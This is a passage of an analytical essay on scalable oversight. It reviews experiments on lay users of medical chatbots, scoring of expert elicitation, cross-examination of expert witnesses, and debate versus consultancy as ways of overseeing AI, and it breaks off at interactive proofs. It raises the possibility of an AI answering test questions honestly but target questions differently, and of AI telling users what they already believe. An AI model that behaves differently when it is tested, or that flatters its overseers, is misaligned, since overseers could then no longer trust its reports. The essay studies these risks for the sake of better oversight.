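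Some users may have recognised the right condition without writing it down. The two losses are also connected, since a user with more medical knowledge could have asked a follow-up question to tell the suggested conditions apart. Still, the figures suggest that better questions alone would not have been enough. Under Premise 2, judging replies also takes domain knowledge, and here judging seems to have been harder than asking.

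People can judge replies badly even when the task needs little specialised knowledge, so domain knowledge would not prevent every failure of judgement. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, a reasoning test for applicants to American law schools, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. They did best when the AI's answers came with written explanations. Even then, they agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers but recovered from only 47.5% of its mistakes.

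People may also be less likely to question a reply that looks finished. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* found that when Claude produced a finished product, such as a document, an app or a piece of code, users were 3.1 percentage points less likely to question its reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context than in other conversations. The PREG model would predict this, because a polished product has few obvious clashes for the reader to notice. But the differences are small, and some users may have tested the product outside the conversation.

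A few of the lay people in the medical experiment asked probing questions. Bean and colleagues describe one who seems to have deliberately withheld a fact and later used it to test the model's suggestions. Others steered the conversation away from a model's mistakes. So people without medical training can sometimes catch errors, although most participants did not reach a right answer.

### Replies to the medical experiment

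One reply is that the chatbots should have asked more questions. Lumley notes that doctors, like lawyers and plumbers, learn in training what to ask people who don't know the field. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that the models had the necessary knowledge but that their training gave them no objective to seek out missing facts. Pretraining teaches a model to continue the text it is given, and that text doesn't show what the patient has left out.

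An experiment with newer models partly supports this. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues sent scripted patient messages to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026. In 9 of 12 cases, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question. When the models were given a short instruction to ask first, this happened in none of the 12 cases.

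The instructed models still missed important questions. One script opened with a vomiting patient who suspected food poisoning. The patient later turned out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin injection, but only one of the three instructed models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply. AI systems designed to ask clarifying questions could make up for some of what users leave out, but users would still have to judge the advice.

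Another reply is that exam-style tests make AI systems look worse than they are in natural conversation. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this, but in response to a different study in *Nature Medicine*. That study made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters to show how urgently a patient needed care, and didn't allow clarifying questions. It reported that the system underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies.

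In the first experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, accuracy rose from 63.6% under exam conditions to 70.1% with natural messages and free answers. In the second, which used the original study's own 60 cases, it fell from 81.8% to 78.7%, so the results do not show that natural conversation is generally better. No people took part as patients in either experiment. A language model rewrote the 60 cases as patients' messages under instructions to keep every fact, so the second experiment could not show what happens when people leave facts out.

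The medical experiment's age is a stronger reason for caution. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are far more capable. The researchers expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether people using those models would also do better.

Experiments with simulated patients cannot settle this. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the model named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people had. It also did well in different scenarios from people. For the same reason, the scripted patients of Hua and colleagues provide only limited evidence about real users. The 2024 figures are therefore better evidence about how lay people ask and judge than about how often a medical chatbot misleads people today.

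### Users who know the field

The medical experiment compared chatbot users with people who had no chatbot, but comparing trained users with untrained ones would have tested premise 2 more directly. Other trials give some idea of what training adds. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students worked on difficult cases, half of them with a language model. Those with the model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. Lay people with chatbots showed no such benefit in the medical experiment, although the two trials also used different cases and measured different outcomes.

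*Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) compared novices and experts as they took a test with an AI assistant. Novices asked more questions, but often copied the test questions word for word, despite instructions not to. The paper suggests they did not know how to break the problem down. Experts mainly used the assistant to check answers they had reached themselves, and were more likely to notice when it made something up. If premise 3 is right, using AI this way would also help them keep their knowledge.

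The copied questions were longer than the experts' own and contained more jargon, so they seemed to come from people with more expertise. An organisation that judged its overseers by how sophisticated their questions sounded could therefore pick the wrong people.

*Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry* reports similar findings from interviews with students. Those with a stronger grasp of the subject wrote more precise prompts and were better at correcting the AI's errors, while weaker students struggled to direct the model or spot contradictions. With practice, all the students learned to specify what they wanted and got more useful replies.

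Questioning an AI system can also produce better results than the system achieves alone. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), people worked with assistants that look up documents before replying, and together they did significantly better than the assistants alone. But people improved the results of the two smaller models more than those of the largest. If that pattern continues, human questioning will add least to the most capable systems.

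## How non-experts question human experts

The lay people in the medical experiment had to think of their own questions and judge the replies alone. Courts and public agencies also rely on people who know more than they do, but they usually give the questioner more help. If that help lets people with little domain knowledge get reliable answers, premise 2 is weaker than the chatbot experiments suggest. Researchers have closely studied two such arrangements: expert elicitation, a set of structured methods for getting and weighing experts' judgments, and the cross-examination of expert witnesses.

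### How expert elicitation works

Organisations use expert elicitation when they need a number but have too little data to calculate it. For example, a health service deciding whether to pay for a cancer drug needs to know how many patients will survive long after the drug's trial has ended. *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment* describes how analysts ask clinicians to predict survival at a particular time, or to pick the most plausible of several projections.

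Suppose a shop owner who knows nothing about databases wants several engineers' judgment of a planned migration. The owner first chooses a quantity that somebody could later measure, so instead of "Is it risky?" the question becomes "For how many minutes will customers be unable to place an order?" The owner then has to clarify the wording, for example by specifying whether to count minutes when the site works but payments fail. Next, a facilitator trains the engineers to express their uncertainty as a range, because people often make their ranges too narrow.

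Each engineer then gives a low, a middle and a high estimate. The true figure should have a 5% chance of being below the low estimate and a 5% chance of being above the high one. The middle estimate should be as likely to be too high as too low.

The last step is to combine the answers, which the main protocols do differently. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts answer privately and then discuss their reasons. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Dietary reference values for sodium*, the group then agrees on what an impartial expert could reasonably conclude from the discussion.

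IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") also includes a discussion, but the experts revise their own answers afterwards and the analyst combines the revised answers mathematically. According to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, IDEA has helped groups predict accurately which research findings will replicate. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) complain in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* that managers of natural resources often get expert judgments through informal and largely untested procedures instead.

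A facilitator can question experts without knowing the subject, but someone who knows it has to help write the questions. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, a study of how an oyster parasite might spread, includes a couple of domain experts on the team that prepares the session, separate from the experts who answer. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the experts who answered also clarified and revised several of the questions. Such help protects a novice from asking questions based on false assumptions, as long as the experts want to help.

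Even after careful questioning, the owner still doesn't know whether to believe the answers. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* concedes that nobody can ensure that the experts' beliefs are accurate, and recommends comparing them with trial data once the data are available.

### Scoring experts with seed questions

Roger Cooke's classical model tests experts before anyone relies on them. Experts answer the target questions, which the organisation wants answered, and also seed questions from the same field, whose true answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. The analyst then gives more weight to the experts who did better on the seed questions. Officials on the Caribbean island of Montserrat relied on the method during a volcanic eruption that lasted from 1995 to 2018.

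*Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) defines two scores. Calibration, or statistical accuracy, measures whether the true values fall inside and outside an expert's ranges about as often as they should. Informativeness measures how narrow the ranges are. An expert who says that every migration will take between a minute and a year will rarely be wrong, but those ranges are too wide to be useful.

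Suppose the shop owner has records of ten earlier migrations at similar shops. Two engineers who haven't seen the records, Ruth and Karl, estimate how long each site was offline. The table shows where the ten true values fell relative to their estimates.

| | Below the low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected with perfect calibration | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
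| Ruth | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Karl | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The true value fell outside Karl's range six times out of ten, when it should have done so about once. To turn this into a score, the analyst first measures the mismatch between the two sets of proportions:

mismatch = Σ s × ln(s / p)

Here s is the observed share of true values in a column, p is the expected share, and the sum runs over the four columns. An empty column adds zero. The mismatch is 0.075 for Ruth and 0.751 for Karl. The analyst multiplies each mismatch by twice the number of seed questions to get 1.5 and 15.0, then looks up the results in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Ruth scores 0.68 and Karl scores 0.002.

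To score informativeness, the analyst compares each expert's answers with a belief spread evenly over all the plausible values. Suppose Ruth's ranges, from low to high value, cover half of the plausible values, Karl's cover a tenth, and both experts centre their ranges. The same kind of formula then gives Ruth 0.37 and Karl 1.76, so Karl is much more informative. But the weights depend on the product of the two scores, which is about 0.25 for Ruth and 0.003 for Karl, so Ruth gets 99% of the weight.

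If Ruth thinks there is a 30% chance that the new migration will keep the site offline for over two hours, and Karl thinks 5%, the combined estimate is just under 30%, compared with a simple average of 17.5%. The owner reached this estimate by comparing numbers with records, without knowing anything about databases.

### How well the scores work

Credentials alone would have been a poor guide, since Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications of the model were statistically accurate. The scores seem to reflect knowledge of the field. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution scored significantly better than their students on technical questions, in both calibration and informativeness.

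A harder test is whether weighting experts by their scores beats weighting them equally. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared the two methods on the same 33 applications. Weighting by score did better in all but one, but the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to judge the result. So Colson and Cooke also set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Weighting by score then did better in 26 of the 33. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would happen about one time in a thousand.

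*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning* raises a further problem with an earlier comparison across 45 studies. The comparison scored each method by calibration multiplied by informativeness. Cooke's method uses the same product to set its weights, so the scoring may have favoured it. Splitting the seed questions doesn't fix this, because Colson and Cooke scored the splits with that product too. Performance weights scored higher because they gave narrower ranges, but equal weights were better calibrated on the questions held back. An owner who mainly fears an unexpectedly long outage might reasonably prefer equal weights.

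The small number of seed questions is also a weakness. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an argument by Bolger and Rowe that ten questions are too few to show whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. In the invented example, if two of Karl's six misses had landed just inside his ranges, one at each end, his calibration score would have been 0.10 and his weight would have risen from 1% to 41%.

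The score also treats the seed questions as independent. If one company ran all ten earlier migrations, a single mistaken belief about that company could distort every answer, so the ten questions would provide less evidence than ten independent ones. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

### What a good record leaves out

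The owner still needs somebody who can choose relevant seed questions. Records from ten tiny shops might be a poor guide to a large one, and only someone who knows what makes migrations slow could judge that. In the Brexit study, an independent facilitator wrote the seed questions from historical changes in food prices. An organisation could keep recording how long outages last after its staff had stopped doing the work, because this can be measured, but it would be harder to retain the knowledge of which records matter.

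The method also scores answers only to questions that somebody has asked. Ruth could be perfectly calibrated about outages while the migration lost every order that arrived during the switch. If nobody had asked about those orders, the owner would get no warning from her record.

An expert with a stake in the outcome might also answer the target question less honestly than the seed questions. Suppose Ruth sells the migration software. She could answer the ten seed questions as well as she can, receive 99% of the weight for the ability she showed, and then understate the risk of a long outage. She could easily tell the two kinds of question apart, because the seed questions are about past migrations and the target question is about the sale. The Brexit study had a similar contrast, with seed questions about past prices and target questions about future ones.

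With human experts, organisations can look for conflicts of interest and ask several people with different employers. An AI system could be harder to check. Its training data may have included the historical records, and a high score would then show only that it had memorised them. A system that can recognise a test could also answer accurately when tested and differently at other times. The owner could mix in questions about other migrations that are about to happen and score the replies later. This would make the test harder to recognise, but it works only for questions whose answers the owner will eventually learn.

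### Cross-examination

Courts seldom have known answers to check an expert's testimony against. They rely partly on cross-examination, in which a lawyer questions the other side's witness in front of a judge or jury who may know nothing about the field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told judges to keep unreliable science out of trials, and named "vigorous cross-examination" as one safeguard against weak evidence that still gets in. Cross-examination works only if lawyers can think of questions that expose flaws and jurors understand the replies.

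Austin (2013), in *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments*, first asked 95 lawyers to represent a young man suing a school board. When he was in kindergarten, a psychologist had given him an IQ score of 74. The board had put him in remedial classes, but later tests found that he was of average intelligence. In one version, the psychologist knew what score to expect before giving the test, which could have biased the scoring. In another, the test gave inconsistent results, with a reliability of 0.64 to 0.73, where 1 would be perfect. The third version had neither flaw.

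Each lawyer could write five questions for the psychologist. In one version, the flaw was that the psychologist had known what to expect. About a third of the lawyers given that version (10 of 29) asked about this, compared with 4 of 61 in the other two versions, although few of the lawyers in the study had any scientific training.

The lawyers did worse with the inconsistent test. They noticed that something was wrong but didn't know enough to ask about it properly. They rated its scientific quality at 3.6 out of 7, compared with about 4.1 for the others, but didn't ask more questions about its consistency. One lawyer asked, "This test had nearly a 30 percent error rate, correct?" The question wrongly assumes that a reliability of 0.7 means 30% of the results are wrong.

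### Questions written by people who know the flaw

Having good questions to ask doesn't necessarily help non-experts judge an expert's evidence. Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999) tested this in *Reasoning about scientific evidence*, using a case about a hostile workplace. Students acting as jurors heard an expert describe an experiment that measured what it was supposed to measure either well or poorly. The lawyer either questioned the expert's research methods or stuck to matters such as qualifications. The jurors judged the research by cues such as whether other scientists accepted it, not by its quality, and cross-examination didn't make them more sensitive to quality.

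Austin and Kovera (2015) got a better result with a longer cross-examination and a simpler flaw. Their expert described an eyewitness study with or without a control group. Austin reports that students who heard questions about the methods rated the study as more valid when it had a control group, while students who heard only an attack on the expert's credentials rated both versions highly. But verdicts did not change, and Austin notes elsewhere that jurors could partly see this flaw without help. In *I Spy with My Little Eye*, McAuliff and Duckworth (2010) likewise found that a missing control group lowered ratings from people who heard no cross-examination, though two subtler flaws did not.

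Austin then tried scripted questions about the psychologist's IQ test. Members of the public watched a filmed trial of about 75 minutes, and the analysis of the expert's evidence covered 192 of them. Some heard a lawyer or judge ask about the test's consistency and the psychologist's expectations, while the others heard only general challenges. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*, a summary of the published version, says that the psychologist, when asked the informed questions, explicitly admitted that her expectations could have made the test invalid. Even so, the type of cross-examination did not significantly affect jurors' ratings of the science or their verdicts.

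When the psychologist had known what to expect, 86% of jurors later said so, compared with about 30% in the other versions. The jurors seem to have remembered the fact without seeing how much it mattered. The researchers acknowledge that a different script might have worked better.

In all these experiments, the people who wrote the informed questions knew exactly what the flaw was because they had put it there. Real lawyers don't have that advantage, though they can pay an expert to help them prepare.

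### Rival experts

Another expert can point out a flaw directly, and *Daubert* also named contrary evidence as a safeguard. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera reports that testimony from an opposing expert usually made jurors doubt both experts, whether or not the first expert's study was sound. Such general distrust may protect jurors from some bad advice, but they also lose the benefit of good advice. The exception was an experiment in which the second expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws and explain why they undermined the conclusions.

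In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) combined rival experts with prepared questions. They divided 192 students into 32 juries and played them a trial about whether industrial chemicals had caused a worker's cancer. One expert presented a sound study of rats, and the other presented a rat study with no control group, less realistic dosing and no peer review. The researchers varied which side had the better study. Every jury heard lawyers attack both experts' credentials and fees, and half also heard questions about the flaws in the weaker study.

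Those questions helped. After discussing the case, jurors who had heard them rated the weaker expert's credibility at 3.5 out of 6, while the others rated it 4.4, and they didn't lose trust in the better expert. They were also more confident in the verdict that the better study supported, but only by an average of about one point on a 22-point scale. Across both conditions, 19 of the 32 juries failed to agree on that verdict within half an hour. Debate between AI systems may face the same difficulty.

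These cases support a limited form of question-only oversight, in which non-experts can question experts usefully if they have known answers, well-prepared questions or a rival expert to help them. Checking against known answers takes the least understanding, since the shop owner could score Ruth and Karl without understanding their work. Jurors had to decide for themselves what an admission meant, and even questions written by people who knew the flaw often didn't help them.

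## What scalable oversight methods assume about the person asking

In the mock trials, jurors often misjudged an expert's evidence even when a lawyer had asked good questions about it. Someone overseeing an AI system may be in a harder position, because the system may know more than they do about everything under discussion. Researchers design scalable oversight methods to let weaker overseers supervise such systems. Each method gives the person different work, so domain knowledge matters at different points:

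| Method | What the person asks | What the person judges | Skill the method assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Smaller questions that help with a hard one | What the answers add up to | Splitting a problem usefully |
| Factored evaluation | Follow-up questions, or none | Whether one small step of an argument holds | Assessing a step without seeing the rest |
| Consultancy | Probing questions to one adviser | Whether that adviser is right | Finding the weak point alone |
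| Debate | Questions to either side, or none | Which of two advisers is right | Following a dispute about a point that an adviser raised |

### Splitting a hard question into easier ones

Iterated amplification trains an AI system on questions that no person can answer or check directly. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a process that starts with a person, H, and an AI system, X, whose answers are random at first. H takes a hard question, asks X a subquestion, reads the reply and asks another. After several rounds, H answers the original question, and X learns to give that answer in one step. As X improves, its help lets H answer harder questions, and X then learns from those answers.

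If training goes well, X approximates "an exponentially large team of copies" of H. The thought experiment HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", describes such a team. As the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), a person answers a question after asking subquestions of copies of themselves, who can ask subquestions of further copies, and so on. Eventually someone has to answer without help, or the questions would be passed on forever.

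The copies know only what the original person knows. A shop owner who has never worked with databases would gain time and labour from a million copies, but no extra facts about databases. Supporters hope that a big enough team of novices could work out by reasoning what an expert knows, but nobody can run HCH to test this. A real X could supply facts that H lacks, though H would still have to ask for them.

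Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transport system. A person might ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. The cost question then splits into questions about construction, maintenance and disruption, and the construction question splits into finding comparable projects and working out how the proposed design differs from them.

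The shop owner could split up the database migration in the same way. The main question is "Will we lose any orders if we run this migration tonight?", and the owner asks X four subquestions:

1. Which parts of the old database hold orders?
2. Does the script copy every record that it finds there?
3. Will the website read orders from the new database afterwards?
4. If something fails, can we restore the backup?

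X truthfully names three parts of the database and answers "yes" to the other questions. The owner concludes that no orders will be lost. This is wrong because customers will keep ordering during the forty minutes of copying. An engineer would have added a fifth subquestion: "Can an order arrive or change while the script is running?"

H needs domain knowledge to choose the subquestions and to decide whether the answers cover the original question. H needs much less of it to weigh the answers against each other. For example, the owner knows better than any engineer whether an hour offline is worse than a lost order. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn such value judgments from H.

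The owner could also tell X to search for risks, as in the transport example. But X learned to answer such questions from H's earlier attempts to split them up. If those attempts never covered changes during copying, X may not have learned to look for such changes.

Christiano and colleagues require little of H. The subquestions don't have to be efficient or complete, as long as they make the answer a little better than X's answer alone. The owner's four questions would meet this requirement because they would catch a script that skipped part of the database. However, a person could meet it many times without ever uncovering the late orders.

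The paper's experiments used five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and a hand-coded program split up the questions in place of H. X learned to solve the puzzles, but Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this gives no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real problems.

### Ought's experiments with people

The research organisation Ought (2018) wanted to divide hard questions into small pieces that people could supervise without knowing the big picture, and it tested whether people could do this. If the method worked, no single overseer would need much domain knowledge.

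Ought first asked participants to split tasks into parts and complete them, but any interesting task needed an enormous number of parts. It then switched to factored evaluation, in which people split up the work of checking someone else's answer. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes this as a game. A judge has to decide what a critic thought of a music album but can read at most 650 characters, far less than the whole review. Two experts have read all of it. One answers honestly and the other tries to trick the judge, but neither can misquote the review. The judge may ask up to six questions. Each question goes to a new judge, who has to decide which expert answered it honestly and can ask further questions.

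Ought expected good questioning strategies to emerge as people played, but they didn't. Participants and staff both struggled to think of any, and many of the strategies participants tried worked only for this game. Ought concluded that a few people would need to concentrate on the problem, and that a background in probability and logic helped. That background is general rather than specific to music, which gives some support to the objection that overseers don't need to know the field. But Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. In an extreme case, one judge's question led to 42 subquestions and more than two months of work by 22 people, and still had no answer.

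Ought (2020) then had people judge arguments without asking questions. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Other participants each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted the argument only if every step passed.

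Ought analysed 2,722 judgments of 49 arguments. Judges' estimates for the same step varied widely, so the results depended heavily on how Ought combined them. Three ways of combining them gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%, when guessing would give about 50%. Small errors also add up when every step has to pass. If judges accept each sound step 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will accept an argument with four sound steps about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

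Judges also had trouble noticing missing evidence. Under one rule they accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had overlooked a lack of key evidence. One claim was that a critic was glad that a banned film's political message had spread around the world. The smaller claims showed that the film was political and that the critic was excited about its spread. None showed that the critic was excited because of the politics, and the critic actually cared about the film's artistic approach to history. The opposing expert could use only quotations, so had no way to point out the gap. The late orders are the same kind of gap, because everything the AI says about the migration can be true.

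### One adviser or two

A person who oversees AI by asking questions alone usually deals with a single AI system. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a judge in a consultancy. Researchers have studied consultancy mostly to compare it with debate.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges chose between two answers to difficult questions about science fiction stories they had not read. In a consultancy, the judge questioned one person who had read the story and who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In a debate, two people who had read it argued for opposite answers. In both formats, the people who had read the story could show the judge short, verified quotations. Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of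 96 consultancies. If the two formats were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time (p = 0.04).

When the advisers were copies of GPT-4, the gap between debate and consultancy disappeared, with judges right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers, and judges did better when it argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one. A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find a gap with AI advisers. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% without any adviser. In the paper's tests with AI judges, accuracy rose when debaters were more persuasive but fell when consultants were. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel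 and colleagues, 2024) also used AI judges, and they were again more accurate after debate than after consultancy.

More recent studies have used factual claims that people might already have opinions about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell slightly from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. The 10-point gap in final accuracy was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but among the sceptics the gap was only 4.7 points and could have been due to chance (p = 0.2).

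In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a stronger adviser, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar topics in science and technology. One question was whether a fusion experiment had set an energy record or had never sustained a reaction. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028) among 92 people who read a debate. It did not change significantly among 80 who questioned a consultant (51.3% to 48.8%, p = 1.0), but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a bigger increase than after debate.

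The final scores in this experiment are only nine points apart, which could easily be due to chance in groups of this size, and 57.6% isn't far above guessing. The changes of mind are better evidence. After debate, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and only 4 switched the other way. After consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

### What the opponent contributes

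Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Nobody else was there to bring it up, so the judge had to work out what to ask for.

In a debate, an opponent who knows the material can choose which point to attack. Suppose one AI system tells the shop owner that the migration is safe, and a second replies, "The script takes forty minutes, and nothing copies the orders that arrive in that time." The owner didn't have to think of this objection, and now has a specific question to settle.

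If this explanation is right, a judge's questions should matter little in a debate, and the evidence suggests that this is true. Carro and colleagues' debate judges improved even though they only read finished debates and asked nothing. The consultancy judges could ask questions and didn't improve. Khan and colleagues tried letting judges speak between rounds, and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, reports that this had little effect on human accuracy.

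Debate therefore weakens the first half of premise 2, that framing good questions takes domain knowledge. The knowledge is still necessary, but the opposing debater can supply it. This works only if that debater knows about the flaw and has a reason to mention it. Michael and colleagues found that the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong.

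The second half of premise 2, about judging replies, is less affected. Debate depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute, and on the judge recognising a successful refutation. In 38% of the debates that judges got wrong, they missed a clear argument from the honest side. In a quarter, they stopped too soon, after a single round, before either debater could answer the other's opening statement.

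### An adviser who is usually right

Most of these experiments make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. This makes the comparison with debate fair, since one of the two debaters always argues for the wrong answer, but a real AI system may be right far more often. Kenton and colleagues themselves call this kind of consultancy a weak baseline.

The results from Rahman and colleagues give an idea of how much this matters. Their judges ended up right in about 84% of the consultancies where the consultant argued for the truth, and in about 37% of those where it didn't. If the consultant had been right nine times in ten and the judges had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have been:

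0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 37% ≈ 79%

That is higher than the 70.1% they reached after debate, although debate might also go better if the AI systems could choose their sides. It is lower than the 90% they would have reached by accepting every answer without asking anything. But overall accuracy is not all that matters, because an overseer is there to catch the one answer in ten that is wrong. These judges would have caught little more than a third of those.

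Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a more realistic adviser. They told 192 people that a language model was usually but not always right, and advised them on how to cross-examine it. Each person answered four questions, on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model answered three of the four correctly. After questioning it, people were right 71% of the time, significantly worse than the model's 75% (p = 0.007).

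When the model's original answer was wrong, 72 of the 192 people (about 37%) still ended up with the right one, the same share as in the COVID-19 consultancies. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model simply gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people got it to contradict itself or worked out the answer by probing it in different ways. So people without special knowledge can expose errors by asking questions, but here they did so for only about one wrong answer in five.

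Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but they did better than the other participants when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so the result needs to be replicated. It fits the idea that people benefit when someone else makes the case against an answer.

Kenton and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they let the AI system choose which answer to defend. With an opponent present, the AI judge was less likely to accept the system's choice when it was wrong, but also slightly less likely to accept it when it was right.

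*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with this fairer kind of consultancy, using AI judges on programming and logic problems. In the debates, a critic could agree or disagree with the proposed answer. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and people may behave differently from AI judges. But if the finding holds for people, an overseer who can't check a criticism may get little from hearing it.

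### Judges who already have an opinion

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The science fiction experiments largely avoided it, because nobody has an opinion about a story they haven't read. In the COVID-19 study, by contrast, judges gave an initial answer before they heard from the consultant:

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Consultancies | Judge right at the end |
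|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 90% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 75% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 19% |

Judges who started out wrong usually corrected themselves if the consultant disagreed with them, but seldom did if it agreed, even though they could ask whatever they liked. This confirmation bias is a serious weakness for consultancy, because AI systems can learn to tell users what they already think. About half the judges who started out right gave up their answer when the consultant argued against it, so many of them trusted the AI more than their own view.

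Looking for outside evidence doesn't necessarily help. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people checked GPT-4's answers by researching them online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

Debate may handle false beliefs better. In the study by Carro and colleagues, 45 of the debate judges began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody has ever achieved controlled nuclear fusion. Their accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44%, so most were still wrong at the end. With so few people, the increase was not statistically significant on its own.

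### What judges bring with them

In an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who talked with a chatbot did better on difficult questions than either the people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who went beyond a single exchange were less likely to be right. They suggest that many participants did well by answering when they already knew the answer and trusting the chatbot when they didn't. If so, part of the apparent benefit of questioning came from knowledge participants already had, and an overseer who had lost that knowledge would not get that part of the benefit.

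Skill also made a difference in debates. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the two best judges were right in all 36 debates they judged, and everyone in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. Most of the judges had experience in competitive debating, and they found out the correct answer after each session, so they could learn from their mistakes. Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed best with the others and explained their decisions well. The results come from judges with good general skills, and none of these studies followed judges whose skills were getting worse.

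The judges in all these experiments were meant to be novices, but those in the science fiction experiments lacked only the text. They could understand any quotation a debater showed them, so their results may not show what oversight would be like after domain knowledge had faded. A shop owner might read the exact line of code that loses the late orders and still not see what it does. The science and technology questions come closer to that situation, and people who had read a debate about them still chose the wrong answer 42% of the time.

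## Checks that work without expert questions

A judge in a debate still has to understand an opponent's objection. Computer scientists have designed checks that require less understanding. The checker draws questions at random, and a false claim has a known chance of failing each one, whatever the answerer does. Where such checks exist, premise 2 looks wrong, because the checker needs no domain knowledge to think of the questions and can judge the replies by a fixed rule.

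These checks come from the theory of interactive proofs, which calls the answerer the "prover". *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) sets out the two properties that such a proof needs. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the checker of a true claim. Soundness means that no cheating prover can convince the checker of a false one, except with small probability. Soundness covers every way of cheating, including ones nobody has thought of, whereas the experiments with human judges could only measure how people did against particular advisers.

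### Checking a product of matrices

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two large ones takes a lot of arithmetic. In 1977, Rusins Freivalds published a quick way to check the result. Suppose an AI system multiplies A by B and claims that the answer is C:

```
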